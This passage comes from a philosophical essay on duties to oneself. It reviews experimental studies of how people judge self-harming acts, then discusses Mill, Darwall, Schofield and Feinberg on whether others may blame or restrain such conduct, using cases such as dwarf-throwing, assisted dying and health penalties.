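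People's politics made more difference to their judgments of acts against oneself than of acts against others. The more and less socially conservative halves of the participants gave similar ratings to acts against others (4.7 and 4.5), but for acts against oneself the more conservative half gave 4.1 and the other half 2.9. This somewhat supports keeping morality narrow on the grounds that we disagree about how to live. I argued earlier that people also disagree about how to treat others, as they do about abortion, but they seem to disagree less about acts such as punching someone.

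Intention mattered less when the character acted on himself. Doing something on purpose rather than by accident added 2.0 points if the victim was someone else and 0.9 if it was the character himself. The researchers connect this with impurity, since a person who catches a disease by accident is just as infectious as one who catches it on purpose. A simpler explanation is that when an act doesn't seem very bad, there is less blame for an excuse to remove. The pattern remained when the researchers standardised the scores for each kind of act separately, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

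In a second experiment, 156 people judged both the act and the person's character on a 100-point scale. They condemned the act (74) more than the character (66) when the act was against others, but the character (41) more than the act (33) when it was against oneself. This fits Aristotle's view, on which Nadia could be intemperate without having wronged anyone. But one of the questions about character was whether the man was "sick and twisted", which few people would say of Nadia for drinking. The first experiment, which used plainer questions, had found no such difference.

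### Hot water or urine

In a later study, *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, the same three researchers, Dungan, Chakroff and Young (2017), asked 526 Americans to imagine that they and a friend must each put a hand in a bucket for three seconds. One bucket holds painfully hot water that will not burn them, and the other holds a stranger's urine, which is sterile. Each participant rated one choice on one question. Those asked about moral wrongness gave an average rating of 4.37 to choosing the urine for oneself and 3.31 to choosing the hot water. When the choice was for the friend, they rated the hot water as more wrong, but the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

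A person who takes the urine leaves the hot water to his friend, so participants may have been condemning what he did to the friend. The researchers therefore ran a second study in which the choices were independent. In it, 128 people rated the wrongness of ten harmful acts, from a pinprick to a broken leg, and ten impure ones, such as French-kissing a cousin or eating one's dog. They showed the self-other asymmetry about harm but not about impurity. Harmful acts scored 53 out of 100 for wrongness if the victim was a friend and 30 if it was oneself, while impure acts scored 48 and 49.

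In the third study, 393 participants each rated six acts. The harmful ones included cutting someone's arm, calling someone fat and ugly, and destroying the money in someone's wallet. The impure ones included smearing cat faeces on an arm and selling a soul to the devil. The person who acted and the person affected could each be the participant or someone else. This time, acts against others scored higher whether they were harmful or impure.

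The researchers then used a regression, a method that estimates how much one rating changes with another while the remaining ratings stay fixed. It gave these results for wrongness, on a seven-point scale:

| | Act against someone else | Act against oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra point of harm adds | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Each extra point of impurity adds | 0.28 | 0.58 |

The first row means that a participant who rated an act two points more harmful than another participant did would typically rate it about one point more wrong, no matter who suffered the harm. The second row means that impurity counted about twice as much toward wrongness for acts against oneself as for acts against others. Participants also rated an act against oneself about 1.75 points less wrong than a comparably harmful and impure act against someone else.

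The first row is evidence against Ogien's claim that harm to oneself is morally indifferent, at least as a report of what people think. If people were indifferent to such harm, they wouldn't judge an act worse for causing more of it. But the researchers' previous study gave a different result, with each extra point of harm adding 0.61 points of wrongness when the victim was a friend and only 0.28 when it was oneself. A correlation also doesn't show that people think an act wrong *because* it is harmful. Li (2025), in *Moral Judgments of Self-Harm and Suicide*, tried to test this by varying how much harm a person did to himself or to others. Participants noticed the difference in harm, but their moral judgments did not change. In both of Li's studies, people who saw more harm to the self still judged the act more wrong, after controlling for harm to others.

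The gap of 1.75 points could mean that people treat the self as special or, as Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt would argue, only that they care about consent. Participants rated acts against oneself as far more consensual than acts against others (5.06 versus 1.52 out of 7). To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to add a case in which a man cuts his friend's arm at the friend's request. Within each kind of situation, people who saw more consent did not judge the act less wrong, but this is weak evidence against the consent explanation, since people can't disagree much about whether a stranger wants his money destroyed.

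### Jumping off the footbridge

Psychologists often study moral judgment with the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander acts. In one version he can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the other he can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Writers usually specify that the bystander is too light to stop the trolley with his own body, which rules out self-sacrifice. Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues (2015) restored that option in *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas*.

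Their first study used 122 students, 98 in India and 24 in the United States. On a six-point scale, students approved of jumping off the footbridge (3.78) more than of pushing someone else (3.31). When the choice was only where to send the trolley, their ratings did not reliably differ between sacrificing the bystander and sacrificing another person. In a second study, 364 students in Iran and 58 in the United States rated sacrifices in a wider range of stories on a scale from −3 to 3. They gave 0.82 to sacrificing oneself, −0.14 to sacrificing a stranger and −0.67 to sacrificing a close relative.

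This is the pattern Slote described, in which our obligations grow stronger as people get closer to us, yet we seem to have none to ourselves. Consent explains part of it, because neither the stranger nor the relative has agreed to die, but consent alone would not make it worse to sacrifice the relative. The result also counts against the idea that people admire whatever choice is worst for the person making it, since losing a child may be worse for a parent than dying.

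The third study is harder to fit to any of the philosophers' explanations. Sachdeva and colleagues asked 186 people online, mostly in India and the United States, each about a single act on the footbridge, illustrated with a drawing. When the participant was the one on the bridge, jumping scored 4.44 and pushing 3.47. When it was somebody else, participants had no reliable preference, yet a man who jumps has chosen his own death in both versions. With only about 46 people judging each version, the researchers may have missed a real difference in the second case. They also mention that people may have felt less involved as onlookers.

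Even the highest of these scores is well short of full approval, and participants in the first study rated jumping only slightly favourably. Finlay thinks it absurd to call a person immoral for giving up his life for others. We can't tell from these scores whether participants would agree, because someone may withhold approval from an act he thinks foolish but permissible.

### Looking for a victim

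Schein and Gray (2018) argue in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* that people judge acts immoral by seeing harm in them. By harm they mean that an agent intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. The more clearly an act fits this pattern, the more immoral it should seem. They give the example "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." "Gish" is not a word, but most readers assume that the man did something wrong. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) had defended an earlier version of the theory in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, which traced moral judgment to a mental template of two minds, an agent who acts and a victim who suffers.

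Schein and Gray's account resembles the narrow view, but it describes how people judge, not how they ought to. It also allows that people may see victims wherever their beliefs suggest them, including souls, nations and future generations. Schein and Gray cite the Hua of New Guinea, who believe that the blood of all members of a community is intertwined, so that a person who defiles his own body endangers everyone. A Hua's duty not to pollute himself is thus the same kind of self-regarding duty as the nurse's duty to rest, because other people will suffer if he neglects it.

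Acts against oneself are a difficulty for the theory because the agent and the victim are the same person. Schein and Gray also say that the more responsible a person seems for what happens, the less we see him as suffering from it. That could explain why people judge those who hurt themselves less severely, but the theory still needs to explain why people condemn them at all.

*Tainting the soul* (Rottman, Kelemen and Young, 2014) tested the theory on judgments of suicide. 174 Americans read eight invented obituaries, which described suicides for half of them and homicides for the other half. Only the word for the cause of death differed. On a seven-point scale of moral wrongness, participants rated suicide 4.90 on average and homicide 6.83. Those who thought a homicide more harmful also thought it more wrong. For suicide, perceived harm did not reliably predict wrongness, but the belief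 that the death had tainted the person's soul did. A second study of 89 people asked separately about harm to others, to the self and to God, and again only the belief in a tainted soul reliably predicted wrongness. Religion alone does not explain the pattern, which also held among non-religious liberals in the first study.

Gray (2014), in *Harm concerns predict moral judgments of suicide*, objected that the researchers had left out people who answered very fast and that one unusual participant had distorted a result. Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014), in *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide*, reanalysed the data from six studies in a way that met both objections. Beliefs about the soul accounted for 34.5 per cent of the variation in judgments of wrongness, and beliefs about harm for 5.6 per cent.

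I don't think these figures show that harm is unimportant. Most participants thought suicide very harmful, and a belief that nearly everyone holds can't explain why people disagree, though it may explain the judgments they share. When the researchers asked why suicide is wrong, participants preferred harm to purity as an explanation. Saying that someone's act has tainted his soul is also close to saying that he has done wrong, so it isn't surprising that the two ratings go together.

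Gray could also count a tainted soul as a damaged one. But if any belief that an act is bad for someone or something counts as seeing harm, it is hard to imagine a moral judgment that would refute his theory. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* criticizes the other side on similar grounds, arguing that researchers use "purity" for so many things that it can describe any moral context they want to study.

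Landy and Shah (2022), in *What drives opposition to suicide*, used experiments instead of correlations. They gave 183 American students short stories about men who had taken their own lives and varied one feature at a time. Students rated each man's act from −7 (the wrong thing to do) to 7 (the right thing to do). Seven of the ten features changed the ratings, including the man's age, how much pain he suffered and whether he had acted on impulse. A painful, incurable illness made the largest difference, raising the average rating from −5.07 to −2.07, though students on average still thought the act wrong.

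One result does not fit the idea of a tainted soul. When the man had lived a life of crime, students thought his death tainted his soul slightly more, yet they judged it less wrong. Landy and Shah also describe experiments by Kollareth and colleagues, who found that Americans and Indians did not generally find harm to oneself more disgusting than harm to others, and made allowances for accidents. So there is no agreed explanation of why people condemn what others do to themselves, though harm and impurity both seem to play some part.

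### Who is wronged?

The experiments can settle whether ordinary moral thought includes the self, and it seems to, though less than it includes other people and with more disagreement. Out, the character in Falk's dialogue, was too confident when he said that nobody uses moral language for what people do to themselves, since participants used it when researchers offered it to them. But few of the acts in these studies resemble the ones philosophers argue about. I know of no experiment on putting up with mockery, wasting a talent or breaking a promise to oneself, and people might react to those quite differently than to eating a dog.

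No experiment can show that participants' moral judgments are right. Many people have condemned sex between men as Kant did, but their agreement was no reason to believe them. Landy and Shah cite interviews which found that people who have attempted suicide face being called selfish and immoral. That is a reason to ask whether such condemnation is fair, which can't be settled by counting the people who share it. The ratings matter more to philosophers who appeal to common sense, and they give some support to Slote and rather less to Ogien.

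The ratings also don't show whether people think they owe anything to themselves. A participant who gives an act 4 out of 7 might think that the person has wronged himself, his family or God, or that he has done something bad without wronging anybody. In a 2012 study that Rottman and colleagues describe, DeScioli, Gilbert and Kurzban came closest to asking this directly. They asked participants whether anyone is wronged when a woman ends her life, and 71 per cent said yes, usually naming her family or the woman herself. They suspected that people first judge an act wrong and then look for a victim. If so, participants may have answered "herself" only because she was the first victim who came to mind.

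No published study seems to ask people directly whether they have obligations to themselves. A good study would need to do more than ask the question in those words, since Singer could say that participants took them as a figure of speech. It might describe Nadia's drinking and ask whether she has failed anyone, whom she has failed, and whether she could have released herself from any obligation. It should also say that she has no family, because participants may otherwise be thinking of her parents.

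Landy and Shah included a somewhat similar story, in which the man had no living family and no close friends who would miss him. Students still rated his act −4.33, compared with −5.08 when the story did not mention family or friends. So most of their disapproval didn't depend on the people he might have left behind. But they could have been thinking of the man himself, of God, or of the value of his life apart from any duty owed to someone.

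## May other people hold you to what you owe yourself?

The participants in these studies judged strangers' acts, which often harmed only the person who did them. Suppose such judgments are sometimes right, and Nadia owes it to herself to stop drinking. That would not settle whether her neighbours may blame her for drinking, or whether anyone may make her stop.

### Faults that concern only oneself

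John Stuart Mill gave the best-known answer in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argues that society may use force or the pressure of public opinion against a person only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". In the fourth chapter, Mill applies this to duties to oneself. When the phrase means more than prudence, he says, it means self-respect or self-development, and nobody has to answer to others for either.

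Other people may dislike the way Peter behaves at the football club, avoid his company and warn others not to copy him. They may also tell him frankly what they think, and Mill wished that good manners allowed more of this. But they may not set out to make him suffer. An old friend who stops seeing Peter because his stories about the club depress her is only choosing her own company, but she is punishing him if she persuades everyone he knows to stop speaking to him until he shows some pride.

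Peter might not notice the difference, since he would be lonely either way. Mill admits that people can suffer "very severe penalties" for faults that concern only themselves, and his distinction depends on whether anyone inflicts the penalty on purpose. But the purpose affects what people do, because a friend who avoids Peter for her own sake has no reason to recruit others, as she might if she wanted to punish him.

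An obvious objection is that people who harm themselves also affect others. A man who ruins his health distresses his family, may become a burden on them and sets a bad example. Mill answers that we should blame him for breaking his duties to others, not for the habit that led him to break them. A father who drinks away the money for his children's food deserves blame for failing his children, and would deserve just as much if he had invested the money sensibly. A policeman deserves punishment for being drunk on duty, but nobody deserves it simply for being drunk. Mill also thinks that a bad example will show other people the harm, if the conduct is as harmful as its critics believe. This is too hopeful in Peter's case, because the next newcomer will see him laughing and may miss the harm.

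Mill's main argument is that the public is a poor judge of private conduct. A majority will often be right about how people should treat one another, because its members are judging their own interests, but when it decides how someone should run his own life, they are at best guessing what is good for him and are usually following their own tastes. Mill imagines a country whose Muslim majority sincerely finds eating pork revolting and bans everyone from doing it. He expects his readers to agree that the majority's revulsion does not justify the ban. The experiments give his argument some support, since people who condemned acts against oneself often reported disgust.

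### Does wrongdoing always deserve punishment?

Mill also makes a stronger claim. He says that faults such as rashness and lack of self-respect "are not properly immoralities", however far a person carries them. To reach this conclusion he needs a link between immorality and punishment, which he supplies in the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). There he says that we call an act wrong only if we think that the person ought to suffer some punishment for it. We may wish that people would do other things, and even despise them for not doing so, while admitting that they have no obligation. Put together, the two books suggest this argument:

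1. An act is wrong only if the person who does it deserves punishment.
2. Nobody deserves punishment for conduct that concerns only himself.
3. So conduct that concerns only oneself is never wrong.

However, Mill uses "punishment" broadly in *Utilitarianism* to include legal penalties, the bad opinion of other people and reproach from one's own conscience. In *On Liberty* he argues that the law and public opinion should leave private faults alone, but gives no argument that conscience should. If Nadia's conscience rightly reproaches her, she suffers one of Mill's three punishments, and her drinking may be wrong even though nobody else has the right to punish her for it.

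Mill's reason for saying that we do not answer to others for such faults also leaves this possibility open. He says that holding people to account for them would not be "for the good of mankind", which is a claim about the effects of letting neighbours police one another. Nadia's self-reproach has different effects. It might help her to stop or make her so miserable that she drinks more, and Mill would have to look at the effects before deciding.

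Francis, who burned his painting to please his brother, seems to feel more than regret. A defender of Mill could say that conscience, properly speaking, reproaches us only for failing other people, and that a woman who scolds herself for wasting her talent feels only regret, but this assumes what the defender has to prove.

### Answering to oneself

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall keeps Mill's link between wrongness and accountability, but replaces punishment with blame. In *What Are Moral Reasons?* (2017), he argues that an act is wrong if and only if a person would be blameworthy for doing it without an excuse. To blame someone, in Darwall's sense, is to demand that they answer for what they did and to imply that they did not have good enough reason to do it. If we think less of Gauguin for leaving his family but accept that his painting gave him sufficient reason to go, we do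 not blame him in this sense.

If duty implies accountability, a duty to oneself must be one that a person can hold herself to. Marcus Singer suggested that this makes no sense. Michael Cholbi replies that people do it all the time. They feel guilty about grovelling to get ahead, and resent the laziness that has ruined their health or talents. They even punish themselves, for example by withholding a treat until they have exercised. Cholbi accepts that people talk more about disappointment and self-respect in these cases, and less about harm and rights. He thinks this shows only that duties to oneself have a different basis from duties to others.

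Cholbi's examples answer the charge that self-accountability is incoherent, but they don't show that the guilt is justified. Schaab, in *Kant and the Second Person*, finds further support for self-accountability in one of Darwall's examples. Arnold is standing on Bella's foot, and she tells him to get off. She expects him to see that her demand is fair, rather than trying to frighten or bribe him, so she must assume that he could make the same demand of himself. On this theory, anyone who can answer to others can also answer to himself.

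By itself this shows only that Arnold can hold himself to what he owes Bella. Schaab adds that Arnold can fairly insist on not being subject to demands that nobody could justify to him. He would therefore act wrongly by giving in to such a demand from Bella, just as he would by ignoring a fair one. This may explain why Peter acts wrongly when he fetches the drinks because the men treat him as their servant. Darwall himself thinks that people who defer too much to others can fail to respect themselves.

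However, Darwall's theory has an awkward consequence. In *Bipolar Obligation* (2013), he distinguishes two kinds of authority to hold people responsible. If Ben refuses to pay his debt to Ana, only she can demand payment on her own behalf, accept his apology or forgive him. But anyone may blame him, as a member of the moral community. Darwall compares this with the law, where the victim decides whether to sue but public officials decide whether to prosecute. He holds that wronging a person is, other things being equal, simply wrong, and so open to everyone's blame.

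If Nadia wrongs herself, she is in Ana's position and may forgive herself. But she has also done wrong, so it seems that all her neighbours may blame her, and Mill wanted to prevent that kind of blame. Someone who accepts both Darwall's theory and duties to oneself has to welcome the neighbours' blame or explain why they should keep quiet.

The second option is better, because a person can deserve blame that others have no business expressing. If Ben forgets his wife's birthday, a stranger on the bus may think badly of him but should not lecture him. Nadia's neighbours have even less reason to speak. They don't know whether she is ill, which might excuse her, or what she has decided after careful thought. Blaming Ben may also support Ana, whereas blaming Nadia would add to the troubles of the only person she has wronged.

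A close friend is in a different position. If she tells Nadia "You owe yourself better than this", she is not demanding anything for herself and may be reminding Nadia of a standard Nadia already accepts. Mill would allow this, since he thinks we may reason and even plead with people about their own good. He would object only if the friend threatened Nadia.

### Protecting people from their earlier selves

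The state can enforce a duty whether or not anyone feels guilty. Many liberals hold that it should enforce duties only to protect people from one another. Paul Schofield, who argues that people owe duties to their later selves, accepts the spirit of this principle but thinks it permits more than liberals suppose.

If Alan's smoking were making a colleague ill without her consent, the state could stop him. But his smoking will also make him ill at fifty, and on Schofield's theory he can't consent to that now on behalf of his later self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Schofield's comparison with *Beauty and the Beast*. Just as Beast can impose his will on Belle by locking her in a tower because he is stronger, Alan can impose his will on his later self because he acts first.

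Schofield would also let the state limit how much people borrow, so that they don't have to work in old age to pay for the pleasures of their youth. He would forbid people to sell themselves into slavery. Mill made an exception for slavery too, because he thought a person who gives up all his future freedom cannot appeal to freedom to defend the choice. Baehni says Schofield is arguing against the idea that politics is only for the sake of others.

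The argument weakens one of Mill's objections to interference, that each person knows his own situation far better than officials do. Alan knows how much he enjoys a cigarette but much less about how it feels to be breathless at fifty, and a health official may know more than he does about his chances. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* also argues that some choices harm people's future selves in ways that would be wrong if done to others. The paper uses this against Cholbi, who thinks that how wrong it is to interfere with someone depends on which of his rational powers the interference targets.

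Schofield's argument may permit far too much interference. Most important choices burden a later self. People have children, take jobs that will hurt their backs, and move to countries where they will miss their friends. If a later self has the same protection as a stranger, the state has grounds to prevent all these choices. Schofield thinks the state could consistently forbid tobacco and allow protein shakes, but this doesn't settle what it should do about motorcycles, sunbeds and rugby.

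He could reply that the state should weigh the benefits as well as the harm. It would have to do this anyway, or it would forbid a man to have his wisdom teeth out next month. But once officials compare the benefits and harms across Alan's whole life, they are deciding whether smoking is worth it for him, which goes beyond protecting one party from another. Mill wanted to leave that decision to Alan.

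Cholbi gives another reason not to enforce duties to oneself. He accepts Kant's point that the law can't make anyone act for the right reason, and adds that some goods depend on how we get them. Relief from toothache is just as good whoever provides it, but a woman training for a triathlon wants to finish it by her own efforts. If a court ordered Nadia's drink to be locked away, her liver would recover but she would have little to be proud of. Debts are different, because Ana gets her five dollars even if a court has to force Ben to pay. This is a good argument against trying to enforce self-respect, but a weaker one against laws about smoking, because Alan needs healthy lungs at fifty and it matters less how he got them.

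The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, by contrast, allowed the criminal law to prevent people from harming themselves only when their choice is less than substantially voluntary, as *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains. On this view someone might take the needles away from the drunk tattooist until morning, but should give them back if he is sober and still wants a tattoo on his forehead. The rule protects people from many choices they would regret, and we can apply it without deciding what they owe themselves. It would not protect Alan from smoking if he understands the risks and could choose to stop.

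### The dwarf-throwing case

In 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned a dwarf-throwing contest at a nightclub. Customers threw Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism, onto an air bed. He took part willingly, for pay, and wore protective clothing. Wackenheim challenged the ban, and a lower court sided with him. In 1995 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the ban. It held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, which mayors have the power to protect. It found that the contest violated dignity by using a disabled person as a projectile, despite his consent and the safety measures.

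Wackenheim complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee that the ban was discriminatory. He said that France had little work for people with dwarfism, and that dignity consisted in having a job. In 2002 the committee rejected his complaint. It reasoned that the ban applied only to people with dwarfism because nobody else could be thrown, and that France had adopted it to protect public order, which involved human dignity.

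Wackenheim's work resembles Owen's evening on the restaurant floor, and we might describe the ban as enforcing a duty of self-respect, though the Conseil d'État did not. It is doubtful that he was breaking such a duty. On Hill's account, a servile person misunderstands or undervalues his rights, whereas Wackenheim knew his well enough to defend them for a decade. He may have regarded himself as a performer. Schofield's argument does not support the ban either, since there is no sign that Wackenheim later wished someone had stopped him.

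The ban is easier to defend as protection for other people with dwarfism, if audiences who pay to throw one man become more willing to humiliate them. Mill could accept this kind of reason, though he would ask for evidence of a definite risk to someone. Wackenheim, the club and its customers would then owe the duty to others. Without such evidence, the court was taking away Wackenheim's living to protect his dignity from his own decision about how to earn it.

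### Choosing to die

Assisted dying raises the same issue with higher stakes. Suppose a dying patient in unbearable pain asks a doctor to help her end her life. Many people think the decision is hers because it is her life. The philosopher J. David Velleman thinks this overlooks "a value in us that makes a claim on us" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), by which he means our value as persons. On his view, what is good for the patient matters only because she matters. So she can't justify destroying herself simply by pointing out that she would be better off, and nobody else could justify destroying her that way either.

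Frances Kamm replies that a person with a good reason, such as unbearable pain, should be free to "decline the honor of being a person". This seems right, because we don't always have to preserve something just because it has great value. Someone who values a marriage deeply may still end it when it brings only misery. Velleman could say that a person is more valuable than a marriage, and that the comparison treats her as one of her own possessions. But if her worth lies in her ability to think and choose, it is strange to honour it by overruling her careful choice, particularly when the pain is about to destroy that ability.

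Schofield criticises Velleman for a different reason. He thinks Velleman treats a person's value as something that merely resides in her, as if she were its guardian. But a guardian, like Dworkin's museum keeper, need not owe anything to what he guards. To explain why the patient owes it *to herself* to live, Velleman would have to give her some say over the duty, and she might then be able to waive it. Schofield leaves open whether a person about to lose her reason to illness or pain has any duty to stay alive, and whether she could release herself from it.

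Even if Velleman were right about her duty, it would not follow that the law should hold her to it. Cholbi also starts from a Kantian view, but according to a review of the essay collection *Paternalism*, he thinks others may intervene to prevent suicide only in some cases. Under Feinberg's test, a person in a sudden crisis may not be choosing voluntarily, so others may protect her until it passes. Most people who intervene do so out of care for her, not to enforce a duty. A patient who has considered her decision for months, with good treatment and advice, is in a different position. Lawmakers might still refuse her request for fear that relatives would pressure other frail patients to die. This is a serious reason, but it concerns what people may do to one another rather than what she owes herself.

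### Blame and bad health

Governments rarely tell people they have a duty to respect themselves, but they often tell them to take responsibility for their health. England's National Health Service asks patients in its constitution to take "personal responsibility" for their health. Some local health bodies in England have delayed non-urgent operations for smokers and obese patients until they stopped smoking or lost weight. In *Against Moral Responsibilisation of Health*, Brown, Maslen and Savulescu (2019) object to treating poor health as a moral failing in this way.

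They argue that it is fair to penalise people only for what they largely control. Chronic disease is more common among people with less money and power. Eating and smoking habits are mostly automatic responses to our surroundings, and many people who try hard to change them fail even with the best support. So a policy that penalises everyone who is obese is likely to penalise some people for something they could not control.

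Brown and colleagues also argue that our reasons to stay healthy are mainly prudential, because health helps us pursue whatever makes our lives go well. People therefore have a *prudential* responsibility for their health, which the state may help them meet without suggesting that they deserve blame. Calling a smoker imprudent does not imply that she deserves a worse place on the waiting list, even if, as a critic might say, a person who can't stop smoking is no more able to be prudent than to be good.

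Alison Hills thinks that we have a moral duty to look after our own well-being, so on her view Nadia's reasons to stop drinking are not only prudential. Hills would therefore reject this second argument, but she could still oppose the penalties. If Nadia owes it to herself to stop drinking, she does not owe it to the hospital, and the hospital has no more right to punish her than a stranger has to collect Ben's debt to Ana. A surgeon may have other reasons to delay an operation, for instance if smoking would make it more dangerous or less likely to work. Those reasons would apply equally to a patient who had damaged his lungs by working in a mine.
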